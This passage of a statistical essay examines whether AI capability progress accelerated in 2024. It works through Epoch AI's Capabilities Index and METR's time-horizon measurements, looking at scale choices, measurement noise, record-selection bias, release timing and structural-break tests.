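*y* = 100 + 55 · ln((*x* − 50) / 50)

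This function always increases over the range in question, so no two models swap places.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, original scale | 100 | 110 | 120 | 138 | 156 | 174 |
| Frontier, new scale | 100 | 110.0 | 118.5 | 131.1 | 141.3 | 150.0 |
| Older type, original scale | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| Older type, new scale | 100 | 110.0 | 118.5 | 125.9 | 132.3 | 138.1 |

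On the new scale, the frontier stays within 1.5 points of a straight line that gains 10 points a year. The average rate after year 3 is only about 1.13 times the rate before it, compared with 1.8 times on the old scale. The older type of model, which improved steadily on the old scale, now seems to be slowing down. So two analysts could rank the same models in the same order, yet one could say that the new method sped up progress and the other that it kept progress going as the old method slowed.

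The new type outscores the older type in years 4, 5 and 6 on both scales. It also takes about 20 months to climb from the level of the year 3 model to the level that the older type reaches in year 6, while the older type takes 36 months. Rescaling changes the number attached to each level but not the date on which a model reached it, so it preserves claims about order and dates but generally not claims about the size of gains.

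| Claim | Does it survive every increasing change of scale? |
|---|---|
| A reasoning model outscored a non-reasoning model released the same month | Yes |
| Nobody set a new record for eight months | Yes |
| One type of model covered the same range of scores in less time than another | Yes |
| One laboratory reached a given level a year after another | Yes |
| The frontier gained points 1.8 times as fast after a certain date | No |
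| One jump was bigger than a normal year's progress | No |
| Progress is linear, or exponential | No |

However, a sudden bend is harder to remove than it appears from the table. On the new scale, the rate of progress at any moment is the old rate multiplied by the function's slope at that score. Just before and just after the bend, the frontier is at the same score, 120, where the slope is 0.79. The rate therefore still rises by a factor of 1.8, from 7.9 to 14.1 points a year. A smooth function can curve the lines on either side of a sharp bend so that their average rates look alike, but it cannot remove the bend itself.

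An analyst with frequent, precise scores could see the corner on either scale, but real data are too sparse and noisy for that. A scale could remove the corner altogether only if it had a corner of its own at exactly the level where the new models arrived, which would be an unlikely coincidence unless something had changed the tests at the same time.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers had a similar argument over "emergent abilities". In 2022, a group of mostly Google researchers described these as abilities that were absent in smaller language models and appeared, often abruptly, in larger ones. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied that many of these leaps came from how researchers scored the answers.

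Suppose a problem has a ten-digit answer, and successive models get each digit right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the models get the whole answer right 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35% of the time. A score that credits only perfect answers stays near zero and then surges, even though the share of correct digits rises steadily. When the Stanford group gave partial credit on arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models improved fairly smoothly with size.

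In 2024, a group at Tsinghua University reported that some abilities stayed at chance level until a model's prediction error in pretraining fell below a threshold. This happened even on smooth metrics, so the choice of metric did not account for every apparent leap. Ho and colleagues cite later work by Schaeffer and others, which found that the metric affects how well researchers can predict benchmark scores. A smooth metric is also not automatically the right one, because a person who needs the entire number to be correct does experience a leap.

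### One score for several abilities

Claims about which models are more capable hold under a change of scale only if the models have a single ranking. When one model is better at coding and another at reading images, their ranking depends on how many tests of each kind the index contains. Ho and colleagues mention an analysis in which Greg Burnham found two main dimensions in largely the same benchmark data. One was general capability. He called the other "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding and weak vision and mathematics that is common among Claude models.

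An average over several abilities can be smoother than any of them. In this invented case, each of three abilities has one year of rapid progress:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 100 | 124 | 130 | 130 |
| Mathematics | 100 | 106 | 124 | 130 |
| Long tasks with tools | 100 | 100 | 106 | 130 |
| Average | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |

The average rises by 10 points every year. An index can therefore rise in a straight line even if progress comes in distinct phases, as long as one ability starts to improve rapidly when another levels out.

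Conversely, an index can bend even though no ability has changed pace. Suppose knowledge improves by 6 points a year and reasoning by 14. Until year 3, three-quarters of the tests are about knowledge, so the index gains 8 points a year. After that, three-quarters are about reasoning, so it gains 12. If a year 3 model that took both sets of tests links the two periods, the index values for years 1 to 5 are 100, 108, 116, 128 and 140. The slope increases by a factor of 1.5 only because the mix of tests changed.

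Lewis suspects that something like this happened to the ECI in 2024. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks that suited them, covering mathematics, coding and multi-step problems. In Lewis's analysis, the slopes of benchmarks from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks, and about twice as steep without the penalty that Epoch AI's earlier fit placed on large values. WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, shows no acceleration.

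The time horizon could have the same flaw. The shortest quarter of METR's tasks are mostly single actions, and most of the rest are longer software tasks. A long task resembles a chain of single actions that must all succeed, so small differences in how reliably models perform each action become large differences in how often they complete the task, as with the ten-digit answers. Progress on METR's tasks sped up around when models had mastered the shortest quarter. If the time horizon does have this flaw, it and the ECI aren't independent evidence that AI accelerated in 2024, because both trends may have steepened when the scores came to depend mainly on harder reasoning tasks.

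This would put a corner in the scale, which a smooth function cannot do. But Lewis rightly calls the evidence far from conclusive. Newer tests may just separate models more sharply, in which case the formula can account for their steeper slopes and still estimate capability correctly. Older tests may also appear to have shallow slopes because most of the models in the data score near the top of them. Lewis did not refit the index separately on older and newer benchmarks, reasoning that with so little data, even a real acceleration could be missed.

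Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics and software engineering can show a one-off jump in mathematics, but not whether mathematics has progressed faster than coding over several years. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales each field's scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

### Four abilities instead of one

The four-axis Bayesian version of the ECI drops the assumption of a single ability. It is meant to measure people and models on the same scales, and a single scale could not describe both. Most people score almost perfectly on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and close to chance on the science questions of GPQA, while many models do the opposite.

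The data cover AI models and nine groups of people, ranging from average humans to committees of experts. Each level of thinking effort counts as a separate test-taker. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, or about six scores per test-taker. The model predicts each score from four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄:

expected score = g + (1 − g) · σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

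Here g is the expected score from guessing, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and the four positive weights a₁ to a₄ describe how much the benchmark draws on each ability. Because the formula adds the abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The team also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the fit did not converge.

Even the additive version at first produced two different sets of axes across repeated runs, because many combinations of abilities and weights fit such sparse data equally well. The team therefore added two assumptions. The first fixes the ranking of some human groups, so that experts, for example, are at least as good as generalists at everything. The second weakly favours improvement within each family of models, with larger expected gains over longer gaps between releases. With both assumptions, all ten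 runs produced the same four axes, which the team named after the benchmarks that define them.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT (visual physics problems) | Whether the best models beat average humans depends on the solution |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath and WMDP (biology and chemistry questions) | Rewards broad recall more than the practice of science |
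| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, the Remote Labor Index and GBAEval | Few human results for comparison |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and similar older tests | Nobody has run the defining tests on current frontier models |

The four-axis model predicted left-out scores much better than a model with one ability, with a difference in total log-probability of about 1,000 (standard error 33). Some of that advantage must come from including people, and puzzles that people find easy, because one scale cannot order these cases. The result is therefore weaker evidence that comparing AI models only with each other requires four numbers.

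The four-axis version is also not ideal for finding phases. It assumes steady gains over time within each family, whereas the original ECI ignores release dates. When a recent model has few scores, this assumption partly determines its position, and on the legacy axis it does so almost entirely. Each axis also relies on the logistic curve, so splitting the index into four does not make its units equal.

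The ten runs produced the same axes but placed the human groups and some AI models differently. In four runs, the human groups averaged 2.71 units lower on agentic capabilities than in the other six, 1.58 higher on legacy question answering and 0.71 higher on fluid intelligence. Eighteen small or older AI models also moved on the agentic axis, nine up and nine down, while the frontier models stayed in place. The two solutions describe the scores equally well, but in the six-run solution the best models have probably passed average humans on fluid intelligence, while in the four-run solution they have not.

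## How smooth progress can look stepped

Even on a scale with equal units, steady progress would not give a smooth line of scores, because laboratories release models at intervals and evaluators measure each one with some error. These two effects alone can make a steady trend look stepped.

### Chance jumps

Suppose the true ability of new models rises by a steady 12 points a year and a model appears every four months, so each should score 4 points higher than the last. Suppose also that each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, which puts about two-thirds of scores within 2 points of the truth. The measured gain from one model to the next combines two separate errors, so its standard deviation is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points.

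A gain of 8 points, twice the expected amount, is then only 1.4 standard deviations above average. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one gain in thirteen is 8 points or more, and as many are zero or negative. Treating the gains as independent, the probability that ten of them include at least one such jump is

1 − (1 − 0.079)¹⁰ ≈ 0.56

An analyst who follows these models for 40 months is therefore more likely than not to see eight months' worth of progress in a four-month period, even though nothing unusual has happened.

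Neighbouring gains are not independent, because they share a model. If that model's score is too high, the gain before it looks too big and the gain after it too small. A false jump therefore tends to be followed by a false slowdown, and this pattern looks like a real breakthrough followed by a plateau. Allowing for this raises the 56% slightly.

The example's most important omission is error that models share. When two models take the same tests, a test that overstates one model's ability often overstates the other's, and this shared error cancels when their scores are subtracted. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) explained that this makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise than the separate estimates. If the errors in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of a gain would fall from 2.8 to 2. Only about one gain in 44 would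 reach 8 points, and the probability of at least one such gain in ten would fall to about 21%.

A shared error that starts on a particular date is more misleading than a random one. Suppose every reasoning model scores 3 points too high because the newest tests happen to suit these models. The first one appears to gain 7 points instead of 4, and its successors stay 3 points too high. This looks exactly like a level shift, and testing more reasoning models on the same benchmarks would only make the shift look more certain.

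The example also assumes that errors are equally large for all models and that true gains never vary. It sets the size of a "jump" in advance, but people usually decide what counts as a jump after looking at the chart, which makes jumps easier to find.

### Records keep the lucky scores

Because the frontier consists only of record-setting models, it favours those whose errors were positive. Here is one invented run of the example, with errors of about the right size that average zero:

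| Month | True ability | Error | Measured score | New record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | Yes |
| 4 | 104 | +3 | 107 | Yes |
| 8 | 108 | −2 | 106 | No |
| 12 | 112 | −1 | 111 | Yes |
| 16 | 116 | +2 | 118 | Yes |
| 20 | 120 | −3 | 117 | No |
| 24 | 124 | +1 | 125 | Yes |
| 28 | 128 | 0 | 128 | Yes |

Each model was 4 points better than the one before, but two of them set no record. The list of records therefore has two eight-month gaps, and three of its five gains are 7 points. The six record holders scored 0.8 points too high on average, while the other two models scored 2.5 points too low.

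This bias grows when more laboratories compete, so it can steepen the line, whereas a constant bias would only raise it. Suppose laboratories release equally able models at the same time, again with errors of 2 points. On average, the highest score is correct with one model, about 1.1 points too high with two, and about 2.1 points too high with four. So three new rivals who match the leader would raise the frontier by half of a normal four-month gain.

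The list of record holders can also change after the fact. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by one ECI point. Epoch AI's data showed GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.3 to 161.0 in early July, and Fable 5 ahead again by 162.5 to 161.7 by September. Fable 5 joined the frontier, left it and rejoined it within three months, though the two models' scores differed by far less than the uncertainty in either. In its January note, METR sensibly advises against caring whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% above the previous best.

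One way to avoid the bias is to choose models without looking at their scores. For its report on acceleration, Epoch AI repeated the analysis using the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. Its broad conclusions stayed the same, so lucky record holders probably do not explain the whole acceleration. This check would not detect errors that all reasoning models share.

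### Uneven gaps between releases

Real records arrive much less regularly than in the example. These are the ECI records that followed OpenAI's o1-mini, according to Epoch AI's September data:

| New record | Gain in points | Days since last record | Equivalent points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 6.0 | 96 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | 104 | 7 |
| o3 | 2.4 | 16 | 55 |
| o3-pro | 0.5 | 55 | 3 |
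| GPT-5 | 2.5 | 58 | 16 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 0.3 | 61 | 2 |

The rate of gain between one record and the next is a poor measure of the pace of progress. Over the whole period, the frontier gained about 13 points a year. The apparent burst of 55 points a year arose because OpenAI happened to release o3 sixteen days after Google's model, and the apparent stalls are gains too small to distinguish from error.

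GPT-4 held the longest lead on the ECI, at 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 later leaders up to June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The next-longest leads were 98 days for o1 and 96 for o1-mini. Epoch AI treats any higher score as a change of leader, so some of these leads ended on differences within the margin of error. A stricter rule would lengthen several of them moderately.

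The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that rivals needed a long time to match an unusually strong model, and that competition has since become much fiercer. Both explanations fit the data on GPT-4's year in the lead better than a general halt in progress does. Anthropic's best ECI score rose by about 7 points between Claude 2 in July 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, but nearly all of that rise was below GPT-4's level, so it doesn't appear in a series that tracks only the highest score to date.

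GPT-4's score may also be slightly too high by chance. The original version scores 126.2, only 0.3 points below Claude 3 Opus, while OpenAI's June 2023 version scores 121.9. The later version may have been worse, but the two intervals overlap, so the difference could be chance. If the original's true score was nearer 122, the frontier gained over 4 points in a year when it seemed flat. A starting score that is too high also makes any line fitted from it less steep.

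### What faster releases do to a trend

More frequent releases can look like faster progress even if every score is exact. Charts of the frontier often plot the best score so far on each day, which produces flat stretches with jumps between them. On most days this line lies below what developers could have released, and the gap shrinks when releases come more often.

Suppose ability starts at 100 and rises by 12 points a year. Developers release one model at the start of the first year, one at the start of the second, and one every month from the start of the third.

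| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the best score so far | 100 | 112 | 129.5 |
| Average after interpolation | 106 | 118 | 130 |

The best score so far seems to gain 12 points between the first two years and 17.5 between the next two. Interpolation, which joins each record to the next with a straight line, gives a gain of 12 points both times and so removes the false acceleration.

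Interpolating daily values also gives each year equal weight in a fitted line. Epoch AI's September data contain one frontier record in 2023 and seven in 2025, so a line fitted to the records alone mostly describes 2025.

Interpolation can't correct a lucky score, because the line still passes through it. It also gives the 352 days of GPT-4's lead 352 values that all come from two scores, so an analyst who treats them as separate observations will be far too confident. Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions with and without interpolation, so the timing of releases does not explain the acceleration it found.

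Frequent releases have a drawback too, because each gain is smaller relative to the noise. In the earlier example, releasing a model every seven weeks instead of every four months would reduce the expected gain per model to 1.6 points, and more than a quarter of new models would appear no better than their predecessors.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the top of the scale

Error matters most for the newest models, because their results determine whether a trend seems to have bent. Error is also largest for these models on METR's tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails. Its suite has no task longer than 30 hours and few close to that length. When a model solves some of the hardest ones, little evidence remains to set an upper limit on the estimate.

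*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's February 2026 estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or about two years of progress at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days.

The first published estimate was even higher, about 14.5 hours, before METR corrected its statistical mistake in March. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. David Rein, also at METR, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), Becker described METR as "increasingly nervous about the measurements" it was publishing, though he still thought that progress was accelerating.

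The 12-hour estimate was twice the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, so many people saw it as a sudden acceleration. At the long-run rate, the horizon should have grown from about 6 hours to a little over 7 in those two months. When METR excluded the public tasks, its estimate was 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost exactly what that rate predicts. The ECI didn't show a leap either. Opus 4.6 set no record on it and scored slightly below GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out the same day. The jump may still have been real, but one estimate this uncertain is poor evidence for a new phase.

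The choice of curve adds to the uncertainty. In March, METR (2026) tried about a dozen ways of fitting the same results. The reasonable ones gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 for Opus 4.6 and usually by less for other models. With few tasks near the 50% point, the estimates depend more on the assumed shape of the curve.

More long tasks would reduce the uncertainty, and adding some already has. The January 2026 suite raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. According to METR (2026), this cut the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 tasks and estimated the length of the rest. In May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

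Mistakes in task length are one example of errors that models share. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's intervals leave these mistakes out, because METR calculates them as if the human times were exact. Witkin also suspects that the times are too long, by different amounts for different tasks. On problems from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the outside contractors. If experts have a bigger advantage on long tasks than on short ones, METR's chart overstates the growth.

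METR replies that its tasks cover a 10,000-fold range of lengths, so such errors would barely affect the long-run trend. Making the longest tasks look twice as long as they are adds one false doubling, and a 10,000-fold range contains about 13. The same mistake matters much more over a single year, which contains fewer than two doublings at the long-run rate, and could make a recent year's progress look about 50% faster than it was. METR accepts this weakness in its January note, and credits Tom Cunningham, a colleague, with the point that wrong lengths for long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

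### Training for the test

Developers know what most benchmarks look like, and they can use reinforcement learning to train models on any task that a computer can grade. If several laboratories start training on the same kind of task within a few months of each other, scores on it will rise quickly, then more slowly once the easy gains are gone. An index made largely of such tasks will show a step, even if the models' usefulness elsewhere improves steadily.

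Epoch AI's results partly fit this explanation. Three of its four measures accelerated, and all three draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where laboratories have concentrated their training and computers can check the answers. The exception was an index built from WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real acceleration. Training on programming may well also produce real skill, in which case the step is real for programming and misleading only as a claim about AI in general.

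Leaked answers would be a more serious problem, because a model could then score well without having the skill being tested. Witkin matched 35 of the task families in HCAST, the largest part of METR's original suite, to METR's records and found that 11 of the 35 had public solutions. In the current suite, METR counts 28 of 157 HCAST tasks as public, along with all five RE-Bench tasks. Leaving out the public tasks changes most models' horizons by only 5–10%, sometimes upwards, so memorised answers probably explain little of the trend. This comparison wouldn't show whether models had practised on tasks that resemble the private ones.

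Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train for benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models. A sudden narrowing of the gap between open and closed models could therefore partly reflect this difference in training.

### Models that nobody outside has tested

The public record dates a model from its release, but the developer may have had it for months. A constant delay moves the whole trend later without changing its slope, while a changing delay bends the trend. Suppose again that ability rises by 12 points a year. A laboratory that shortens its delay from eight months to two will release an extra six months of progress, or 6 points, during the change. A laboratory that lengthens its delay will seem to stall. Anthropic has sometimes held back its best models altogether, and those models don't appear in the record.

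Evaluators also create gaps in the data. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, often publishes the results much later, and skips some releases. In May 2026, METR's page had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and METR warned readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

OpenAI's o3 shows how much the choice of date can matter. Epoch AI lists its publication date as 20 December 2024, three days after the release of o1, and its release date as 16 April 2025. By release date, the record rises fairly evenly, from 142.7 for o1 to 144.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and 147.1 for o3 in April. By publication date, it jumps 4.4 points in three days and then stays flat for nearly six months, until o3-pro slightly exceeds it in June. Using the publication date probably exaggerates the jump, because the score is for the model OpenAI released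 in April, which may have been better than the one it announced in December.

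## How to test for a change of trend

To test for a change of trend, analysts fit several equations to the list of records and see which fits best without needless complexity. Epoch AI did this for the ECI and dated an acceleration to April 2024. Its analysis covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a record, from DeepMind's Gopher at 104.0 points to Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0.

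### Four equations and their forecasts

Let *y* be a record score and *t* the time in years since the first record. Each equation also has an error term, omitted here, for whatever it doesn't explain.

| Trend | Equation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + b·t | The frontier keeps gaining *b* points a year |
| Line with a bend | y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ) | It gains *b* points a year until the breakpoint τ, then *b* + *c* |
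| Line with a jump | y = a + b·t + J·s(t), where s is 0 before τ and 1 afterwards | It gains *J* points once, then *b* a year as before |
| Smooth curve | y = a + b·t + q·t² | The yearly gain itself grows by 2*q* every year |

In the bent line, the slope ratio is (b + c) / b. The quadratic in the last row is only one of many smooth curves, and an exponential, for example, would speed up more sharply later.

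Epoch AI fitted only the first two equations, but its published scores are enough to fit the other two in the same way. Here the jump is fixed at 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

| Fit to the 17 records | Points gained per year | Forecast for Nov 2026 | Forecast for Nov 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10.9 | 162 | 173 |
| Bend on 8 April 2024 | 8.3, then 15.5 | 170 | 185 |
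| Jump of 7.1 points on 12 Sept 2024 | 8.8 | 160 | 169 |
| Quadratic | 6.0 at the start, 16.3 at the end | 172 | 192 |

The jump model gives the lowest forecast, even though it includes a breakthrough, because it treats part of the recent progress as a one-off gain. By November 2027, its forecast is 23 points below the quadratic model's, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

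### Is the better fit worth the extra complexity?

A residual is the gap between a real score and the fitted one. The straight line puts the frontier at 121.7 when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and GPT-4 scored 125.8, so its residual is 4.1. A least-squares fit is the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. That sum is 237 for the straight line and 138 for the bent line.

That comparison alone proves nothing. A straight line is a bent line with *c* set to zero, so the bent line can never fit worse, even on pure noise. Two standard scores, AIC (the Akaike information criterion) and BIC (the Bayesian information criterion), therefore charge for each extra parameter:

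AIC = n · ln(RSS / n) + 2k

BIC = n · ln(RSS / n) + k · ln n

Here *n* is the number of records, RSS is the sum of squared residuals and *k* is the number of parameters. Lower values of AIC and BIC are better. AIC estimates how well an equation would predict new data of the same kind. BIC approximates how probable the data are under each equation. With 17 records, BIC adds 2.8 for each parameter, compared with 2 for AIC.

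Epoch AI counted two parameters for the straight line (its starting level and slope) and four for the bent line, which adds a second slope and the date of the bend. Adding the bend lowers the first term of the AIC by 9.2 and raises the penalty by 4, so the AIC is about 5.2 lower, which favors the bent line.

| | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Line with a bend | 43.6 | 47.0 |

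Taking the exponential of half the difference in AIC gives an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of the bend. The same calculation with BIC gives a Bayes factor of 5.7. If one of the two equations is right and both were equally likely beforehand, that Bayes factor implies a probability of about 85% for the bend.

AIC penalizes extra parameters too little when data are scarce. The usual correction adds 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1), which is 0.9 for the straight line and 3.3 for the bent one. This reduces the bent line's advantage from 5.2 to 2.7 and the evidence ratio from 13.5 to about 3.9. Statisticians normally also count the size of the noise as a parameter, which lowers the ratio to about 2.2. The bent line still scores better, but the margin should not persuade anyone who had good reason to expect a straight line.

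### How Epoch AI found the bend

Epoch AI tried 5,000 breakpoints between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the dates in its data. For each one, it fitted two line segments that had to meet at that date. The smallest sum of squared residuals came from a breakpoint of 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after, a ratio of 1.85. This two-segment fit accounts for 96.5% of the variation in the record scores, but a single straight line already accounts for 94%, since almost anything that rises steadily will fit a rising series well.

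According to a correction on the published page, Epoch AI originally fitted the segments one after the other and shifted the second so that they met. After someone suggested that this made the second segment fit worse, Epoch AI fitted both at once. The slopes changed by about 0.1 points a year, and the breakpoint moved from 9 April to 8 April.

To measure uncertainty, Epoch AI used a bootstrap that resampled whole models. For each new set, it worked out which models held records and fitted the bent line again. The middle 90% of the results were:

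| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Points per year before the bend | 6 | 11 |
| Points per year after the bend | 13 | 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | 17 March 2023 | 19 August 2024 |

The ranges for the two slopes don't overlap, which is the best evidence in the analysis that the pace changed. But the ratio between the slopes could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.1, so the size of the change is very uncertain. The range for the date of the change is 17 months long. It begins three days after GPT-4's release and excludes the launches of ChatGPT and the first reasoning models.

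In a separate exercise, Epoch AI resampled the 17 records 2,000 times. The bent trend scored better than the straight line on AIC in 90% of these samples and on BIC in about 80%. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one or two models. It doesn't show a 90% chance that the bend is real, because every sample comes from the observed records, and if those look bent by chance, most of the samples will too. An analyst has to simulate straight trends to find out how often they would look bent.

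The bootstrap also treats each model's score as exact, although the early scores are very uncertain. Epoch AI usually excludes models from before 2023 but included some to get a longer series, and it advises in its newsletter that the older scores be treated with caution. Megatron-Turing NLG, which set the third record in January 2022, scores 110.0 with a 90% interval from 93.9 to 127.2. Epoch AI says its conclusions hardly change when these models are excluded. Without them, though, the slow period before the bend is mostly the year when GPT-4 led.

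### The trends that Epoch AI did not test

Epoch AI at first compared the bent line only with a straight line. It acknowledged that it had not tested a smooth exponential, and did so later in the comparison of eight curves. A better fit than a straight line shows that progress was uneven, but not that it changed pace on a particular date.

The other fits to the same 17 records show how much this matters. The small-sample correction uses Epoch AI's way of counting parameters.

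| Trend | Parameters | Sum of squared residuals | AIC | AIC corrected for small samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 237 | 48.8 | 49.6 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 180 | 46.1 | 47.9 |
| Bend, date chosen by search | 4 | 138 | 43.6 | 46.9 |
| Jump on 12 Sept 2024 | 3 | 161 | 44.2 | 46.0 |

After the correction, the bend is only 1.0 better than the quadratic and 0.9 worse than the jump, which is close to a tie. These data aren't enough to distinguish a lasting acceleration from gradual acceleration or a one-off gain, although the three have very different implications for 2027.

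A fifth description fits much better than any of these. If the jump can fall on any date and go in either direction, the best fit is a *downward* jump of about 16 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. The frontier gains 15.7 points a year before and after the jump. The sum of squared residuals falls to 89 and the AIC to 36.1. This equation has four parameters, like the bend, so the small-sample correction affects both equally.

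A record can't fall, so in practice the downward jump is a pause. The frontier rose quickly until GPT-4, barely moved for a year and then rose at about its earlier pace. Lines fitted separately to the two periods have similar slopes, with the five records up to GPT-4 rising by 14.6 points a year and the twelve from Claude 3 Opus onwards by 16.0. The bent line can't represent a pause, so it fits a single, slower slope of 8.3 points a year to the early rise and the flat year together.

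The pause is far from established. Four of the five early records fall within 97 days, their scores are very uncertain, and a search that allows jumps in both directions has more chances to find a good fit. The pause also has ordinary explanations. GPT-4 may have been unusually far ahead of its rivals, or it may have scored too high by luck. If the pause is real, only the slow year needs explaining, because progress after April 2024 was no faster than in 2022.

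### The price of searching for a date

Choosing the best of many dates makes a bend look more significant than it is. The standard test compares the improvement in fit with the noise that remains:

F = (RSS of the line − RSS of the bend) / (RSS of the bend / (n − 3))

For Epoch AI's bend, F is about 99 divided by 9.9, or 10. If somebody had chosen 8 April 2024 before seeing the data, an F above 4.6 would have been significant at the 5% level and one above 8.9 at the 1% level, so the bend would have been significant at both. But nobody chose the date in advance, and the largest of many F values will often be high by chance.

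The right threshold for F across the 5,000 dates lies between the one for a single test and the one for 5,000 independent tests, because moving the bend by a few hours barely changes the fit, so neighbouring dates give almost the same F.

Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, worked out where. The ordinary theory breaks down because the date means nothing if there is no break, so the data contain no information about one of the parameters. The remedy is to calculate the statistic at every permitted date, take the largest value, and compare it with the largest values that arise when nothing has changed. In a correction of the same title, Andrews (2003) published more accurate thresholds from 100,000 simulations. For a break in one parameter they are:

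| Part of the data searched | Threshold at 5% | Threshold at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| The midpoint only | 3.79 | 6.63 |
| Middle half | 7.87 | 11.28 |
| Middle 80% | 9.11 | 12.59 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 13.17 |

The threshold more than doubles once the analyst searches half of the data, and it keeps rising as the search nears the ends. Near an end, one segment contains so few points that it can fit them almost perfectly, so analysts exclude the edges. Epoch AI searched roughly the middle 80%, so its F of 10 passes the 5% threshold narrowly but misses the 1% threshold.

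Bai and Perron (1995), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, extended this approach to several breaks. This is closer to what people mean by three generations of models, which would require at least two changes. They offer three tests:

- One compares no breaks with a fixed number of breaks, using the best combination of dates. Its 5% threshold for a single break is 9.63, because they search the middle 90% of the data.
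- One compares no breaks with any number up to a chosen maximum. Its threshold is 10.17 when the maximum is five, so the analyst pays a little more for not saying how many breaks to expect.
- One starts from the breaks already found and tests each segment between them for another. The analyst adds breaks one at a time and stops when no segment shows a significant improvement.

Bai and Perron also showed that if an analyst looks for one break in data that contain two, the estimate will, with enough data, settle on whichever real break reduces the squared residuals more, rather than on a date between them. So a single bend in April 2024 would not rule out another change later, for example with agentic models. But the bend divides the 17 records into groups of six and eleven, and few analysts would trust a search for another break in so few points.

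Their examples show that reasonable methods can find different breaks in the same data. In an equation linking wage growth to inflation and unemployment, the step-by-step test found one break, in 1973, while BIC selected two, in 1966 and 1975.

Neither set of thresholds strictly applies to the ECI, because both are for large samples and there are only 17 records. Bai and Perron's thresholds also exclude explanatory variables that trend over time, and here the explanatory variable is time itself. The correct threshold for Epoch AI's bend could be higher or lower than 9 or 10, so a result that passes this narrowly is best treated as suggestive.

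An analyst can avoid the problem by simulating data that resemble the real data and counting the false alarms. Ho and colleagues tested their own version of the search this way. They simulated models and benchmarks that improved at a steady rate, gave each model a random quarter of the benchmarks, and mapped abilities to scores with noise added. They then searched for a bend and counted an acceleration whenever the slope ratio passed a set threshold. On average, 38% of these searches found an acceleration that wasn't there. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the amount of noise and the length of the period.

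The method caught real accelerations quickly. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all models sped up. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method as an alarm that should prompt further investigation, and suggest replacing it with more principled tests.

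On their real data, the same search also found a bend in April 2024, where the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a ratio of 1.95, just short of the 2.0 they required. In ECI points, the slopes are roughly 8 and 17 a year, close to Epoch AI's figures. This agreement adds little evidence, because both analyses use much the same benchmark scores and search for a bend in much the same way.

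### A bend before the first reasoning model

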